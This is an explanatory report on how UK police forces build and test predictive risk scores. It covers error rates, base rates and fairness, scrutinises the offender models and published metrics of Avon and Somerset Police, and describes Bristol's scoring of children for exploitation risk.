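# Predictive policing in UK police forces: how risk scores are built and used, and where errors enter

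## How a police risk score is built and how its errors are counted

Predictive policing is the use of statistics on past records to estimate where crime will happen, who will commit it or who will suffer it, so that police can act beforehand. UK forces score places by the chance of burglary or street crime there in the coming days. They score people, mostly those already in police databases, by the chance that they will offend again or become victims. They also score incidents, commonly grading calls from the public with THRIVE (threat, harm, risk, investigation, vulnerability and engagement). A risk score is the resulting number or grade, which ranks the place, person or incident by the estimated chance or seriousness of a future event.

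Babuta and Oswald's *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing* (2019), a paper for the defence and security think tank RUSI, traces predictive policing tools in Britain back to at least 2004. Amnesty International's *Automated Racism* (2025) lists at least 33 UK forces that have used such systems, 32 of them to score places and 11 to score people. But a force that has used a system may only have tried it briefly. Many of the mapping projects Babuta and Oswald looked at were short trials that never became routine.

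Money explains much of the spread of risk scores among police forces. Police budgets fell from 2010 to 2015 and were only just getting back to their 2010 level when Marciniak (2022), in *Algorithmic policing*, described the offender scores of one English force. A force with fewer officers has to choose which suspects to visit and which jobs can wait. A ranked list helps it choose and gives it a way to justify the choice if it turns out badly. Central government also offered forces money earmarked for digital projects, which Babuta and Oswald thought might lead them to choose software even where something else would have worked. Forces are still short of money, and RUSI's *Police Reform at a Glance* (2026) puts their combined shortfall at close to £1 billion by 2027.

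Each force decides which tools to use. In a November 2022 House of Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Rules* (2022), a government minister said that "chief constables ultimately decide when and how to use new technologies", within the law set by Parliament and with regulators and advisers around them. The Law Gazette reported that the Lords committee whose report prompted the debate had complained of "a new Wild West", in which all 43 forces in England and Wales could buy or commission whatever they wanted. This may change. The UK government said in a January 2026 White Paper that the 43-force model was no longer fit for purpose, and it has since set up a national body, Police.AI, to check police systems and help forces adopt them.

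### From a burglary to a score and back

Marciniak does not name the force he studied, but he gives the formula it has used since 2016, which is simple enough to work through by hand. Mark, an invented suspect, is 24 and has two burglary convictions.

A risk score starts with police records. For example, a householder reports a break-in, a neighbour remembers a car, a detective links the car to Mark, and prosecutors charge him with a third burglary. Any of those links can be wrong, and a mistaken link looks the same as a correct one in the database. Marciniak's force counts only offences that ended in conviction or are still before the courts, a rule its developers adopted to limit the bias in police records. Mark's third burglary therefore counts while the case is open, even if a jury later acquits him.

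The developers then choose an outcome, the recorded event that the model will predict. They would like to predict burglaries, but they only have data on charges and convictions. A man who breaks into five more houses without being caught appears in the data as someone who stopped offending.

The next step is to choose the predictors, the recorded information that the model takes as input. This force uses only offending data from the past two years: the time since the last offence, the number of offences and the average gap between them, sorted by type of crime. A wider choice of data can bring in ethnicity indirectly. Babuta and Oswald say that home address and the number of times officers have stopped and searched someone, for example, may act as proxies for it. They also point out that people from poorer backgrounds tend to use public services more, so police often hold more data about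 them, which can raise their scores.

Fitting the model means finding the rule that best links the predictors to the outcome in past cases. The force uses a decision tree, which splits past offenders into smaller and smaller groups, each time using the predictor that best separates those who reoffended from those who did not. Suppose Mark's record puts him in a group of 200 past offenders, of whom 60 reoffended. His estimated risk is 60 in 200, or 30%. That figure is the group's reoffending rate, and it reflects nothing about Mark except the few facts that put him in the group. An error can enter here if the people in the training data differ from the people the force scores. Marciniak's force fitted its tree on prolific offenders but applies it to every suspect and convicted offender in its database, so it may well overstate the risk of those who seldom offend. *Risk assessment tools in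 policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026), a paper by academics and police staff, reports that COMPAS, a widely used American tool for predicting reoffending, was built and tested mainly on men and overstated the risk for women.

The force next multiplies Mark's 30% by a harm score. Each type of crime has a weight, such as 100 for murder and 40 for burglary, and the harm score is the sum of the weights for every offence on a person's record. Mark's three burglaries add up to 120, so he scores 0.3 × 120 = 36. A man with one murder and the same 30% chance of reoffending would score 30, below Mark, even though the force set its weights to put violence ahead of property crime. If the detective was wrong about the car, the third burglary should not be on Mark's record. Without it he would score 0.3 × 80 = 24, or probably less, because the tree also uses the number of offences.

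The force has to decide what score counts as high risk. If it sets the threshold at 35, Mark is above it and a man who scores 34 is below, though there is no substantial difference between them. Kent and colleagues call such cut-offs essentially arbitrary. A threshold also magnifies earlier mistakes. One wrongly linked burglary has now moved Mark into a different category of treatment.

An officer who sees Mark's score of 36 may defer to it and overlook something the formula leaves out, such as a new job. Or she may raise it because of his string of burglaries, which the formula has already counted. Kent and colleagues warn about both mistakes. They cite Guay and Parent (2018), in which clinicians' overrides seemed to make a tool's predictions worse, but would still allow overrides for circumstances the tool does not cover, with written reasons.

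Suppose police decide to visit Mark every week because he has a high risk score. An officer notices a stolen bicycle in his hallway that nobody would have seen in the home of a man police don't visit, and the new offence seems to confirm the score. Patrol maps risk the same feedback loop, since officers record crime where they go. But the visits might also steer Mark into drug treatment and away from burglary. As Kent and colleagues note, the data will then show a high-risk man who did nothing, and anyone checking the tool will count his score as an error. Detecting more crime through the visits makes the tool look more accurate than it is, while preventing crime makes it look less accurate. Separating these effects would take a randomised trial, which Kent and colleagues think possible but expensive.

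### Counting the errors

Suppose the force scores 100 people and checks their records two years later. Twenty have reoffended, so the base rate (the share of all scored people for whom the predicted event occurs) is 20%. The tool had flagged 24 people as high risk, and 12 of them reoffended.

Suppose a tool scores 100 people and flags 24 of them, and 20 of the 100 reoffend, including 12 who were flagged. The 12 people who were flagged but did not reoffend are false positives, and the 8 who reoffended without being flagged are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend, here 12 of 24, or 50%. Recall is the share of people who reoffend whom the tool had flagged, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Accuracy is the share of all 100 people whom the tool classified correctly, here the 12 who were flagged and reoffended plus the 68 who were not flagged and did not, or 80%.

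The tool's 80% accuracy is no better than that of flagging nobody, which would also be correct for the 80 people in 100 who did not reoffend. The two accuracies are equal whenever the tool's precision is exactly 50%, because its flags then add as many correct answers as they remove. A headline accuracy figure is therefore close to useless without the base rate beside it.

Lowering the threshold raises recall but lowers precision. If the force flagged 50 people and caught 17 of the 20 reoffenders, recall would rise to 85% and precision would fall to 34%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Kent and colleagues suggest that many false positives may be tolerable when a flag brings extra protection to someone at risk of domestic abuse, but not when it keeps a suspect in a cell before trial. They add that, where specialist staff are already stretched, false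 positives also take help away from people who need it.

With the same recall and false positive rate, a tool is much less precise when the offence is rare. The tool above wrongly flags 12 of the 80 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 15%. If it is used on 1,000 people, only 10 of whom will commit the offence in question, and recall stays at 60% and the false positive rate at 15%, it will flag about 155 people, 6 of whom will commit the offence. That is a precision of roughly 4%.

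A tool is well calibrated if, among all the people to whom it assigns a 30% chance of reoffending, about 30 in 100 go on to reoffend. A tool can rank people in the right order and still be badly calibrated. For example, if it doubled everyone's true chance, the order would stay the same but every estimate would be too high. Kent and colleagues found that researchers report calibration far less often than ranking. Mark's final score of 36 cannot be tested for calibration because it is not a probability. Only the 30% estimate used to calculate it can be compared with what happens later.

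### Why equal precision gives unequal false positives

Suppose the same tool scores two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 20% have a record of reoffending within the period, and in the second, 10% do. Precision is 50% and recall is 60% in both groups.

| | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended, according to the records | 200 | 100 |
| Did not reoffend | 800 | 900 |
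| Flagged as high risk | 240 | 120 |
| Flagged and reoffended | 120 | 60 |
| Flagged and did not reoffend | 120 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6.7% |

Half the people flagged in each group will reoffend, so an officer can read a flag the same way in either group. But among people who will not reoffend, those in the first group are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the second.

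No one has to intend this, and it follows from the base rates alone. With precision at 50%, every correct flag comes with one wrong one. Correct flags number 60% of the reoffenders, so the group with twice as many reoffenders gets twice as many false positives, and it has fewer non-reoffenders to spread them over. In general:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × base rate / (1 − base rate)

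The first two factors are identical for the two groups. The last is 0.25 for the first group and 0.11 for the second.

The force could insist on equal false positive rates, but precision or recall would then fall in one of the groups. If it raised the second group's rate to 15% and kept recall at 60%, it would flag 135 people wrongly and 60 rightly, so 31% of those flagged in that group would reoffend, against 50% in the first. If it instead lowered the first group's rate to 6.7% and kept precision at 50%, it would flag only about 53 of that group's 200 reoffenders. Kent and colleagues cite a closely related proof by Kleinberg and others (2016) that, outside very constrained cases such as equal base rates, no tool can be calibrated in both groups and also have equal false positive and false negative rates.

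The best-known dispute over risk scores is about error rates that differ between groups. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS produced more false positives for Black defendants and more false negatives for white ones. The company behind it replied that the difference came from the groups' different recorded reoffending rates, and both claims can be true. Kent and colleagues lean towards calibration, because if "high risk" means one thing for women and another for men, the officer has to guess the correction. They still treat the decision about which errors a force should accept as an ethical choice that depends on how the score is used.

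### Scores against unaided judgement

The main argument for risk scores is that officers estimate risk anyway. A sergeant without a tool still decides who looks dangerous, and usually nobody counts the false positives. On this view, a tool should be judged by whether it does better than the sergeant.

The evidence that risk assessment tools predict offending better than unaided judgement was for a long time weaker than many people thought. In a 2021 review of earlier reviews, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that none had compared the two directly, that two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or before, and that 89% had serious flaws. Many of the studies used legal or administrative decisions as a stand-in for judgement. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, then pooled 31 direct comparisons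 covering 45,673 risk judgements. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgement did, and the advantage held after the team allowed for weak studies and for differences in setting and outcome measure. Some work disagrees, notably a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid in which lay people did as well as the risk tool COMPAS, but Kent and colleagues report that critics found serious faults in that study's method, and conclude that an imperfect tool is often better than none.

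The tools could still be poor. In *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage*, Ryland, Burghart and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 tools that police use, in studies covering 256,125 people. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the event received a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The pooled results ranged from 0.64, for violence by a partner, to 0.73. They thought the evidence for routine use was limited, though some newer tools did much better. They also found that researchers reported false positives, false negatives and calibration inadequately, so for many tools outsiders could not draw up a table like the one above.

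*Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* (2023) reports that psychiatrists' assessments of dangerousness lost credibility in the 1970s and 1980s because of the proportion of people they wrongly labelled dangerous. Structured tools also produce false positives. In a review of 73 samples by Fazel and colleagues in the BMJ, the median precision of tools for predicting violence was 41%, so 59 of every 100 people flagged had no later violent offence on record.

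Every figure in this field, for tools and people alike, depends on what was recorded. If both groups of 1,000 in the earlier example really reoffended at 20%, but police caught every reoffender in the first group and only half of those in the second, the records would contain 200 reoffenders and 100, exactly as in the table. The second group's lower base rate would result from weaker detection, and 100 of its recorded "non-reoffenders" would in fact have reoffended. No calculation on the recorded figures could reveal this. Using convictions instead of arrests as the outcome doesn't help, because both leave out the offences that nobody traced to anyone.

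Kent and colleagues accept the point and say that accuracy here means accuracy in predicting recorded outcomes. They think good tools can reduce the distortion, particularly tools that predict violent crime. Burglary is a harder case. Householders may report the break-in, but the burglar enters the outcome data only if somebody identifies him, and police are more likely to identify a man they already visit every week.

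## Avon and Somerset Police: the offender scores and their test results

Outsiders can rarely count a police risk tool's errors because the people who test it publish too little. Avon and Somerset Police, whose area includes Bristol, is a partial exception, because freedom of information requests have revealed test results for its models and a full list of the predictors in one of them.

### How the programme grew

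The force says it began using predictive models in 2013. In *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, a June 2026 investigation for the newsroom Liberty Investigates and WIRED, Wilding and Burgess report that in 2014 the force's budget was shrinking, its chief constable was suspended, and an official report had criticised it for not following procedures meant to protect victims of domestic abuse. The force's head of performance responded, "We believe predictive analytics is the solution."

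In August 2016 the force bought Qlik Sense, commercial software that pulls records from several databases into dashboards, which the force calls apps. Around the start of 2019 the BBC's *Apps cut crime in Avon and Somerset, claims police chief* reported that the force had 60 apps. Some showed which callers rang most often or which districts created the most work for officers, and one tracked likely repeat offenders. Since 2010 the force had lost £78 million from its budget and 655 officers.

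Andy Marsh, the chief constable at the time, told the BBC that the apps should help prevent another case like the 2013 killing of Bijan Ebrahimi, a refugee from Iran who had a disability and died in a beating on an estate in Bristol. But Ebrahimi had complained to the police for seven years, and the force was found to have been institutionally racist in how it handled those complaints. The force already had the information, and a dashboard does little to help when officers have decided not to believe the victim.

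Marsh also said that repeat crime and antisocial behaviour had started to fall around the hotspots the apps identified. The BBC report does not compare these hotspots with similar places where officers worked without the apps, and crime tends to fall anyway in places picked because it is unusually high. The force's best figure, 99.9% of emergency calls answered within ten seconds, measures call handling, not how well anyone can predict who will offend.

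According to Avon and Somerset Police's *Data science* page, the force's own staff built every model, mostly decision trees and regressions, and Qlik Sense mainly displays the results on dashboards. Until June 2024 the staff worked in SPSS Modeler, a statistics package. *Cops need to come clean on predictive policing of 250,000 people*, a 2020 opinion piece in The Bristol Cable, instead credited Qlik with the predictive software.

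The most relevant dashboard here is the Offender Management App, which Wilding and Burgess report was designed to hold data on around 300,000 people. They also report that one senior officer spoke of a "league table" of the area's most dangerous criminals. The Bristol Cable had earlier put the number at about 250,000, covering every known offender in the area and one resident in six, each with a score from 1 to 100 that gave extra weight to violent crime. The number of people with a current score is probably smaller than either figure. The force told John Pegram, a campaigner who is on the app, that he had no score because nothing had linked him to an offence in the past two years. Avon and Somerset Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessments (DPIAs)* (2024) records that the force has a signed data protection impact assessment for the app, the written risk assessment that the law requires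 before high-risk use of personal data.

Nobody outside the force can say exactly how many models it has run. The journalists Wilding and Burgess found at least 23, for risks that included burglary, going missing, failing to turn up in court and becoming a victim of domestic abuse. The force says it has deployed 40 to 50 since 2013. The journalists' figure is a minimum drawn from documents, and it includes models that the force says it built but never used. The force's figure covers only deployed models, but it includes some that forecast demand for police time rather than scoring people. Elle Pearson, a doctoral researcher who interviewed more than a dozen police and council staff, told the journalists that at first nobody could say what data they had or which system used it. A joint project with Bristol City Council produced some of the models, which scored children for their risk of exploitation.

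### What goes into a score

Avon and Somerset Police's *Community Safety App and Early Intervention App* (2025), a reply to an information request, gives the most detailed account of the predictors. It lists all 91 predictors in one model, which scores people for violence against others and feeds a dashboard called the Early Intervention App. Each predictor is the number of offences of one type, in one period, that police records link to the person as the offender.

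The list covers 13 types of crime, including burglary, robbery, drug offences, public order offences and violence against the person. For each type, the force counts offences over seven periods: the last 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and from 3 to 6, 6 to 12 and 12 to 24 months ago. For example, the predictor Offender_Robbery_03M_06M is the number of robberies linked to a person between three and six months ago.

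If police linked Mark, the invented burglar from the previous section, to burglaries one month, eight months and three years ago, his burglary counts for the last 3, 6, 12 and 24 months would be 1, 1, 2 and 2. His counts for the three earlier periods would be 0, 1 and 0. None of these counts would include the burglary from three years ago, and his other 84 predictors would all be zero.

Many of the 91 predictors repeat each other. The other three counts can be worked out by adding those for 0 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 12 and 12 to 24 months, so 52 of the predictors contain all the information in the 91. The repetition also spreads mistakes. If the detective was wrong to connect Mark's car to last month's burglary, that false link raises four predictors. The crime types seem to overlap as well. Domestic abuse has its own entry beside violence, so an assault on a partner may count under both.

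The force Marciniak studied counted only offences that had led to a conviction or were still before the courts. Avon and Somerset counts offences to which a person is "linked as the offender", but did not define "linked" in its reply. If the term includes suspects who were never charged, the model will count some real offenders who escaped prosecution and some people who did nothing.

The list contains no ethnicity, address or income. The force says it uses no protected characteristics and tries to avoid data that depend on an officer's opinion, such as warning flags without set criteria. However, it runs separate violence models for children and adults, so a person's age, a protected characteristic, determines which model is used. The inputs seem to have been wider in 2020, when Jonathan Dowey, then the force's business intelligence manager, told The Bristol Cable that its modelling drew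 mainly on crime incidents, records of calls and dispatches, and demographic data other than ethnicity. The force also once bought ACORN, a commercial product that classifies neighbourhoods by social type, but says it never used the data.

Dropping demographic data does not change whom police choose to investigate. The Bristol Cable reported that a Black person in the area was four times as likely as a white person to be arrested. Any of those extra arrests that result from where officers look will still raise the counts.

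### The models in use in June 2025

In June 2025 someone asked Avon and Somerset Police which predictive models it was using and how well they performed. The force's response, *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025), lists nine models and gives the accuracy, precision, recall and Matthews correlation coefficient of each. The first three are defined in the previous section and the fourth is explained below. The response omits the follow-up period of each test and the threshold above which a person counted as flagged.

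The table gives the force's figures, rounded. The last column is a calculation made here from the force's precision and recall.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Published Matthews coefficient | Highest possible coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violence, child victims | 0.991 | 0.954 | 0.943 | 0.950 | 0.948 |
| Violence, child offenders | 0.971 | 0.725 | 0.376 | 0.720 | 0.522 |
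| Violence, adult victims | 0.9995 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Violence, adult offenders | 0.9992 | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.984 | 0.990 |
| Victim (general) | 0.994 | 0.904 | 0.628 | 0.903 | 0.753 |
| Offender (general) | 0.992 | 0.755 | 0.339 | 0.712 | 0.506 |
| Non-crime, level 1 | 0.919 | 0.761 | 0.252 | 0.753 | 0.438 |
| Non-crime, level 2 | 0.643 | 0.708 | 0.141 | 0.684 | 0.316 |
| Non-crime, level 3 | 0.595 | 0.566 | 0.894 | 0.730 | 0.711 |

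The Offender Management App appears to use the general offender model. Wilding and Burgess report that the app's model finds one in three of the people who offend and is wrong about one in four of those it flags, which matches the force's recall and precision figures for the general offender model.

The force did not publish a base rate for the model, but it can be calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall if all three come from a single test. For every 100 people who reoffend, the model finds 34, misses 66 and wrongly flags 11 others, which makes 77 errors. An accuracy of 99.2% (0.9925 before rounding) means 752 errors per 100,000 people, which implies a base rate of about 976 reoffenders per 100,000.

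For every 100,000 people, the model flags 438, of whom 331 reoffend and 107 do not. It misses another 645 who reoffend. Flagging nobody would be correct for 99.0% of people.

Three-quarters of the people the model flags reoffend, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 of everyone in the test. That precision is well above the median of 41% that Fazel and colleagues found for tools predicting violence. But two-thirds of those who reoffend have no flag, so an officer can infer very little about safety from a missing flag.

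A base rate under 1% is also surprisingly low for people whom police have already linked to crime. Either the test followed them for a short time, or it included many people with no new police records for years. The same calculation on the adult violence figures implies that 3.9% of the people in that test committed further violence. Violent reoffending is part of all reoffending, so it can't be more common among the same people over the same period. The force must have run the two tests on different people or over different lengths of time, which means readers can't rank the models by comparing their rows.

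### A coefficient that is too high

The Matthews correlation coefficient sums up all four kinds of result in one number. It is 1 if every flag and every non-flag is right, 0 if the flags are unrelated to what happens, and −1 if every one is wrong. Write TP for people correctly flagged, FP for those wrongly flagged, FN for reoffenders whom the model missed, and TN for people correctly left alone. Then:

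coefficient = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)]

Unlike accuracy, it gives no credit for flagging nobody when the event is rare. The same formula can also take this form:

coefficient = √(precision × recall × A × B) − √[(1 − precision) × (1 − recall) × (1 − A) × (1 − B)]

Here A is the share of non-reoffenders the model did not flag, and B is the share of unflagged people who did not reoffend. Neither can exceed 1, so the first square root is at most √(precision × recall). The second square root is never negative, so subtracting it cannot raise the coefficient above that limit.

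For the general offender model, that limit is √(0.755 × 0.339), or 0.51. The force published 0.712, which is inconsistent with its other figures for the model. The published figures for seven of the nine models exceed the limit, although the child victim model's does so by only about 0.001.

The long decimals in the force's figures suggest an explanation for most of these. For the child offender model, the smallest whole numbers that reproduce the accuracy, precision and recall are 5,122 children, of whom 197 reoffended and 102 were flagged, 74 of them correctly. Any multiple of these numbers would fit too, but the child victim model also fits a test of exactly 5,122 children, and both adult violence models fit a test of 43,580 adults. These matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the accuracy, precision and recall for each violence model very probably come from a single test.

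From those counts, the true coefficient for child offenders is 0.509. The published 0.719912507 equals precision minus the number of wrongly flagged children divided by the number of unflagged ones, 74/102 − 28/5,020, to all nine decimal places. The same formula reproduces the published coefficient for all four violence models and the first two non-crime models. A statistic called markedness is calculated the same way but uses the number of missed cases (123) instead of the number of wrongly flagged children (28), so somebody probably put the wrong count into a formula. For the third non-crime model, the published coefficient is the average of precision and recall.

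Neither sum reproduces the coefficients of the two general models. If the figures come from different tests, that could explain the mismatch, but the counts per 100,000 calculated above would then be unreliable too. These calculations use the published figures, and the force has not confirmed them.

The mistake inflates the coefficients of the weaker models most. For the level 2 non-crime model, the published coefficient is 0.68, but calculating it from the other three figures gives 0.19. The models would have looked fairly strong to anyone at the force who used this column to decide which to keep.

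### Are the adult violence results too good?

According to the counts that fit the force's figures, the adult offender model assessed 43,580 people, 1,682 of whom police later linked to violence. It flagged 1,701 people, 26 of them wrongly, and missed 7 offenders. The adult victim model missed 3 of 2,320 victims. Ryland and colleagues found that police tools generally rank people only moderately well. The force's model for child offenders missed 123 of 197.

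Results like these could reflect leakage, where information about the outcome gets into the inputs and makes a test look better than real use will be. For example, one predictor on the force's published list is the number of violent offences linked to a person in the last three months. If the developers were predicting who would commit violence between January and March but took the counts from the database as it stood in April, the predictor would already include the offences the model was supposed to predict. The victim models could have a similar problem, depending on what "repeat" means in the force's description of them. If it means two incidents within the same two years that the predictors cover, the model is counting incidents that have already happened. Testing a model on the cases used to build it would also inflate its results.

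The child offender model's recall of 38% is some evidence against leakage, because the force presumably prepared its data for children and adults in the same way, and a leak should have raised that model's recall too. Adults have longer records, which may make them easier to predict, but that hardly explains only seven misses in 1,682. The published figures don't show whether there was a leak, but someone with access to the code could quickly check whether the predictor counts stop before the outcome period starts.

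An officer who believes that 98 of every 100 flagged adults will be violent again has little reason to doubt the flag on any one of them.

### Crimes filed as non-crimes

The last three models score records. Police log some incidents as non-crimes, meaning that no offence took place. The force describes the models as data quality models for finding non-crime records that do contain a crime, at three levels it doesn't define.

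A misfiled crime is missing from the crime figures, and presumably from the offence counts behind the offender scores. Based on the counts that fit the force's figures, the level 1 test covered 66,564 records. Of these, 6,533 contained a crime, and the model found 1,644. About 39% of the test records at level 2 contained a crime, and about 51% at level 3. These percentages mean the force has been misfiling crime on a large scale if the records were ordinary ones, but they don't show how common the mistake is if the developers chose records that already looked suspicious.

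None of the three models finds misfiled crimes well. The level 2 model finds one in seven. The level 3 model finds nine in ten, but it flags about 81% of all the records to do so. Of the records it flags, 57% contain a crime, compared with 51% of records picked at random, so it saves an officer who has to re-read them almost no work.

### The Eticas review and the force's replies

Wilding and Burgess obtained a much longer run of data, more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models that the force says it used between 2017 and 2024. They gave it to Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms, which found that most of the models had low precision and that in some cases the data appeared to show "genuinely poor predictive performance". A model for predicting burglars had a precision below 10% for more than three years. Eticas also found that the metrics of several models shifted sharply, which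 it considered unusual for well-governed models in operational use.

A model with low precision can still be useful, because few people commit a burglary in any given period. If 1 in 200 of the people scored did so, a model with a precision of 8% would identify them at 16 times the rate of random selection. That might justify a leaflet about drug treatment, but hardly a weekly police visit. The sharp shifts are harder to excuse, because offenders' behaviour seldom changes abruptly across a whole region. A sudden jump suggests a change in the data, the threshold or the code. An officer who had learned what a score of 80 meant one month could be misled by the same score the next.

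A spokesperson replied that the force had chosen not to deploy some of its models, including the burglary model. The spokesperson said the force still had years of performance data for that model because the audit ran automatically on a static file, which nobody deleted after the decision.

That may be true, in which case the burglary model's bad results harmed nobody. It would also mean that an automatic check kept recording a model's failing results for more than three years and nobody at the force switched the check off. Outsiders also cannot tell how many of the 36,000 scores describe models that officers relied on, which weakens both the Eticas verdict and the force's claim that it monitors its models regularly. The Bristol Cable reported in 2020 that the force's software analysed how likely a person was to commit burglary, though it may have been describing a different model or a plan.

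The force also said that it scores each model's performance and updates or turns off any with problems. The June 2025 figures are somewhat consistent with this, since all six of the models that score people, out of nine in total, have a precision above 70%. But the force stopped using SPSS in June 2024, a year before it published those figures, and may have rebuilt its models and changed its tests at the same time. Better models, stricter selection or an easier test could each explain the improvement.

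The force's evidence on bias was a screenshot of a "bias check app", which compared the average risk scores of white people and people of colour and found no significant difference. Eticas responded that tracking ethnicity in this way does not test whether the model produces discriminatory outcomes. It called the lack of more detailed testing by ethnicity, gender and social class a significant omission.

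Two groups can have the same average score and still be treated very differently. Suppose everyone in one group scores 50, while in another group half the people score 20 and half score 80. Both groups average 50, but if officers act on scores above 70, they will act on half of the second group and nobody in the first. A proper check would compare false positives, false negatives and calibration in each group, which would require counts of correct and incorrect flags. When the June 2025 requester asked for data on true and false positives, the force replied that it held no such record apart from the model scores.

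### "Risk of reoffending"

On its data science page, Avon and Somerset Police says that none of its predictive analytics "assess the likelihood for an individual to commit a crime". It adds that none of its models calculates the likelihood or probability of any action or event, and that they instead give officers a risk score to aid professional judgement. In its June 2025 reply, the force's full description of the general offender model was "Risk of reoffending". The descriptions of the two violence models for offenders begin the same way.

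The two statements may be compatible, because a score from 1 to 100 can rank people without being a probability. Mark's 36 in the previous section, for example, was not a probability. If the force means only that a score of 80 is not an 80% chance of reoffending, that is a fair point, and officers should know it. But the force also published precision and recall for these models, and those figures only make sense if a flag is a prediction that the person will reoffend. A model that ranks people by their risk of reoffending assesses how likely they are to commit a crime, whatever scale it uses.

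Wording affects what the public can find out. In 2026 a request asked Avon and Somerset Police to list the artificial intelligence systems it was using or testing. The force interpreted this as standalone products, not every system with some AI in it, and named four, including Microsoft Copilot Chat and the evidence software NICE Investigate. Someone who relied on that answer would not learn that the force scores offenders. A direct request about the force's "Reoffender" model also went partly unanswered, and the ICO's *Chief Constable Avon & Somerset Constabulary* (2025), a ruling by the regulator for information rights, held that this broke freedom of information law.

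The force told Wilding and Burgess that it was "identifying an independent party" to review its models. No such review had come to light by early December 2026. The Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance Bristol Townhall* notice invited residents to a campaign meeting on 1 October about the force's "crime-predicting" technology. Marsh runs the College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales and hosts Police.AI. He has said it is examining around 100 AI tools already in use, including predictive policing tools, so that other forces can adopt those that pass its tests.

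## Bristol: scoring children for risk of exploitation

From 2016 to 2023, Avon and Somerset Police and Bristol City Council scored children for the risk that someone would exploit them. They combined police records with those of schools, social workers, housing offices and the benefits system, whereas the offender scores in the previous section come from police records alone.

### The Think Family Database

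The work followed Operation Brooke, an investigation into the sexual exploitation of children in Bristol that put 13 men in prison. A March 2016 review of the case criticised the agencies for reacting to abuse after it happened and for missing patterns among victims and offenders.

By then a joint team was already combining the agencies' data. Wilding and Burgess report that in 2015 a few council and police staff moved into a Bristol police station under Gary Davies, a former chief superintendent who led the council's support for children and families. Davies thought the agencies easily spotted families in crisis but missed those approaching one, because each agency had only some of the relevant information. A school might notice that a girl was absent more often, while the police knew that she had just witnessed domestic abuse for the first time. Neither fact alone would bring in a social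 worker, but the two together might. The team took the name Insight Bristol.

The Think Family Database, launched in 2016, brings together police reports and data on school attendance, housing, benefits, social care and health. Bristol Health Partners' *Think Family Database shows how joining up data can add value* reports that most of the datasets are updated weekly. In June 2026 The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* reported that the database covered about 475,000 current and former residents. Bristol City Council's *Insight Bristol* page gives about 55,000 families, which would mean more than eight people in each. In 2021 *How a police and council database is predicting if your child is at risk*, by Hurfurt, head of research at the campaign group Big Brother Watch, gave a much lower count of at least 170,000 people from 54,000 families. Former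 residents may explain part of the gap.

The team did not ask residents for consent and relied instead on "legal gateways", laws that let public bodies share personal data to meet a duty such as protecting children. Davies told Wilding and Burgess that asking would have created a false impression, since the council and the police have to keep these records whatever a family wants. The council later offered an opt-out in its tax letters. Officials from the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, who reviewed the project in 2021, had reservations and wrote that "Legality is not the same as legitimacy".

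### How the sexual exploitation model made a score

Bristol City Council's *How your data is used in modelling* describes the two parts of the model, and Insight Bristol (2019), an entry for a policing prize, gives most of the detail.

A program first searched police data for known risk factors, such as reports that a child had gone missing, and added them up into an initial score. This step drew on the experience of police intelligence analysts.

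The other part was a predictive model, which needed an outcome to learn from. Convictions were little use, because few cases reach court and many victims report the abuse years later. The team instead used about 1,000 children to whom the charity Barnardo's had assigned a specialist worker. Somebody had referred each child to Barnardo's, which had assessed the risk and accepted the case. A child could therefore be included without anyone reporting a crime, but only if somebody had noticed a possible risk. If professionals seldom suspected exploitation in children who attended school every day, few such children would be in the group, and the model would learn to treat good attendance as a sign of safety.

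The team then used each child's records as they stood on the day the Barnardo's worker started working with the child. Later records would have described a child whom a worker was already protecting, so the model would have learned the wrong pattern. Wilding and Burgess describe the Barnardo's data as anonymised, but somebody must have been able to match each child to the right police and school records.

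The model used over 90 predictors for each child, including episodes of going missing, school absence and exclusion, offences, teenage pregnancy, homelessness, domestic abuse, mental health concerns, drug and alcohol problems, and involvement with social workers. It also counted these for the child's family, so a brother's drug use could raise a girl's score. It then scored each child by statistical similarity to the Barnardo's group.

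The model also looked at whom the child knew. Police staff link victims and suspects to a report, though not necessarily to each other, so the team inferred relationships from shared events. The model treated two people as associates if they appeared together in at least three events, such as crimes, intelligence reports or missing person reports. It then measured how many of a child's associates carried a risk of exploitation, how high that risk was and how close they were to the child. Requiring three events reduces chance links. But police record more events for people they deal with often, so two teenagers whom officers regularly find in the same park will look more closely connected than two who meet at home.

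The final score was the higher of the analysts' score and the model's. Suppose Ellie, an invented 14-year-old, has gone missing four times but attends school and has no social worker. The analysts' factors give her 75, and the model gives her 40 because she has little in common with the Barnardo's group. Her final score is 75. Her classmate, who is in care and has been excluded from school, might get 10 from the analysts' factors and 70 from the model, for a final score of 70. Taking the higher score means that one method can catch a child whom the other misses, but also that a false alarm from either method can set the final score.

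### Criminal exploitation and the poverty objection

Criminal exploitation of children often involves dealers forcing or grooming them to carry and sell drugs. Bristol City Council says its model for scoring children's risk of this dates from 2019. Wilding and Burgess, and also The Bristol Cable, report that the model used data from many agencies, including whether a family was behind with the rent or receiving housing support and whether a child received free school meals.

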